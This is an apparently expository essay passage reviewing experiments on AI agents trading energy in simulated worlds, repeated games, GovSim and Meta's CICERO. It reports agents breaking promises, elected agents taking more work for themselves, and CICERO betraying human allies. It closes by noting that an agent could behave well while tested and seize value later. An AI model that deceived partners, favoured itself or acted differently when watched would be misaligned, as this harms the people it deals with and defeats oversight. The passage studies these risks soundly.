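Researchers have begun to test what AI agents do when they can trade. In the most relevant study (*AI Agent Economics*, August 2026), Zhang and Shang built 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but had no instructions about how to treat one another.

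Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay in the game, plus 0.08 units each time it called its model, and dropped out when it had none left. The initial supply would last about eight days at the average rate of use in the main experiment, and each world ran for up to 25 days. To earn more energy, agents had to solve cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day for all six agents, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

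In an earlier test world without any work, agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders but never gave each other energy. Once they could earn it, they started to trade and lend. The main experiment compared six worlds in which an elected agent decided who got the puzzles with six in which the winner had only a title and the software assigned work at random. The other twelve worlds kept the elected agent's power and changed one other feature at a time:

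| Type of world | Number of worlds | Transfers of energy | Loans | Promises of access to work | Promises kept | Promises clearly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election winner assigns work | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Election winner has no power | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral words for political terms | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
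| Running out of energy has no effect | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 1 |

The 86 transfers in the main experiment came to about 135 units, or roughly 1.6 each, which is a third of what an agent used in a day. Two of the twelve worlds had no transfers. But 32 of the 34 gifts to agents that couldn't cover the next day's charge gave them enough to do so, and 30 of the recipients were still active afterwards.

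When energy no longer affected survival, the agents almost stopped making transfers but still competed for work. They held 89 contested elections, promised one another work, and traded votes for access to work five times. Across all 24 worlds, agents made 54 promises of access, kept 15 and clearly broke 2. The other 37 were neither kept nor clearly broken, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI agents keep their word.

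Elected agents who controlled the work gave themselves much more of it than elected agents without that control received by chance. Inequality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.085 higher in the worlds where they had control, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. They also ran things more smoothly, leaving fewer days without any work assigned and excluding agents for shorter periods. Still, those who controlled access took a larger share, which is a reason to care who would run courts and banks.

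But none of this tests respect for property. The software enforced every balance, and energy moved between agents only when its owner gave it away, so the agents could not steal. All six agents also began with equal resources, no humans took part, and the most an agent could lose was its place in a 25-day simulation.

Older experiments gave agents more room to behave badly, but the stakes were also tiny. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play short repeated games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated with a cooperative partner, but after a single betrayal it never cooperated again. Such an agent would protect itself well against cheats but could turn one misunderstanding into permanent conflict, which is a serious flaw in a stag hunt. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents shared a limited resource such as a fishing lake, even the best model exhausted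 the resource in about half of the runs.

CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, beat the average human player partly by forming alliances with people and then breaking them. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and its players have no enforceable contracts and no dealings after the game ends. Salib and Goldstein's model predicts roughly what CICERO did under those conditions. No experiment has yet given AI agents a realistic chance to seize something valuable. Researchers would struggle to design one, because an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it had a real chance to seize something.
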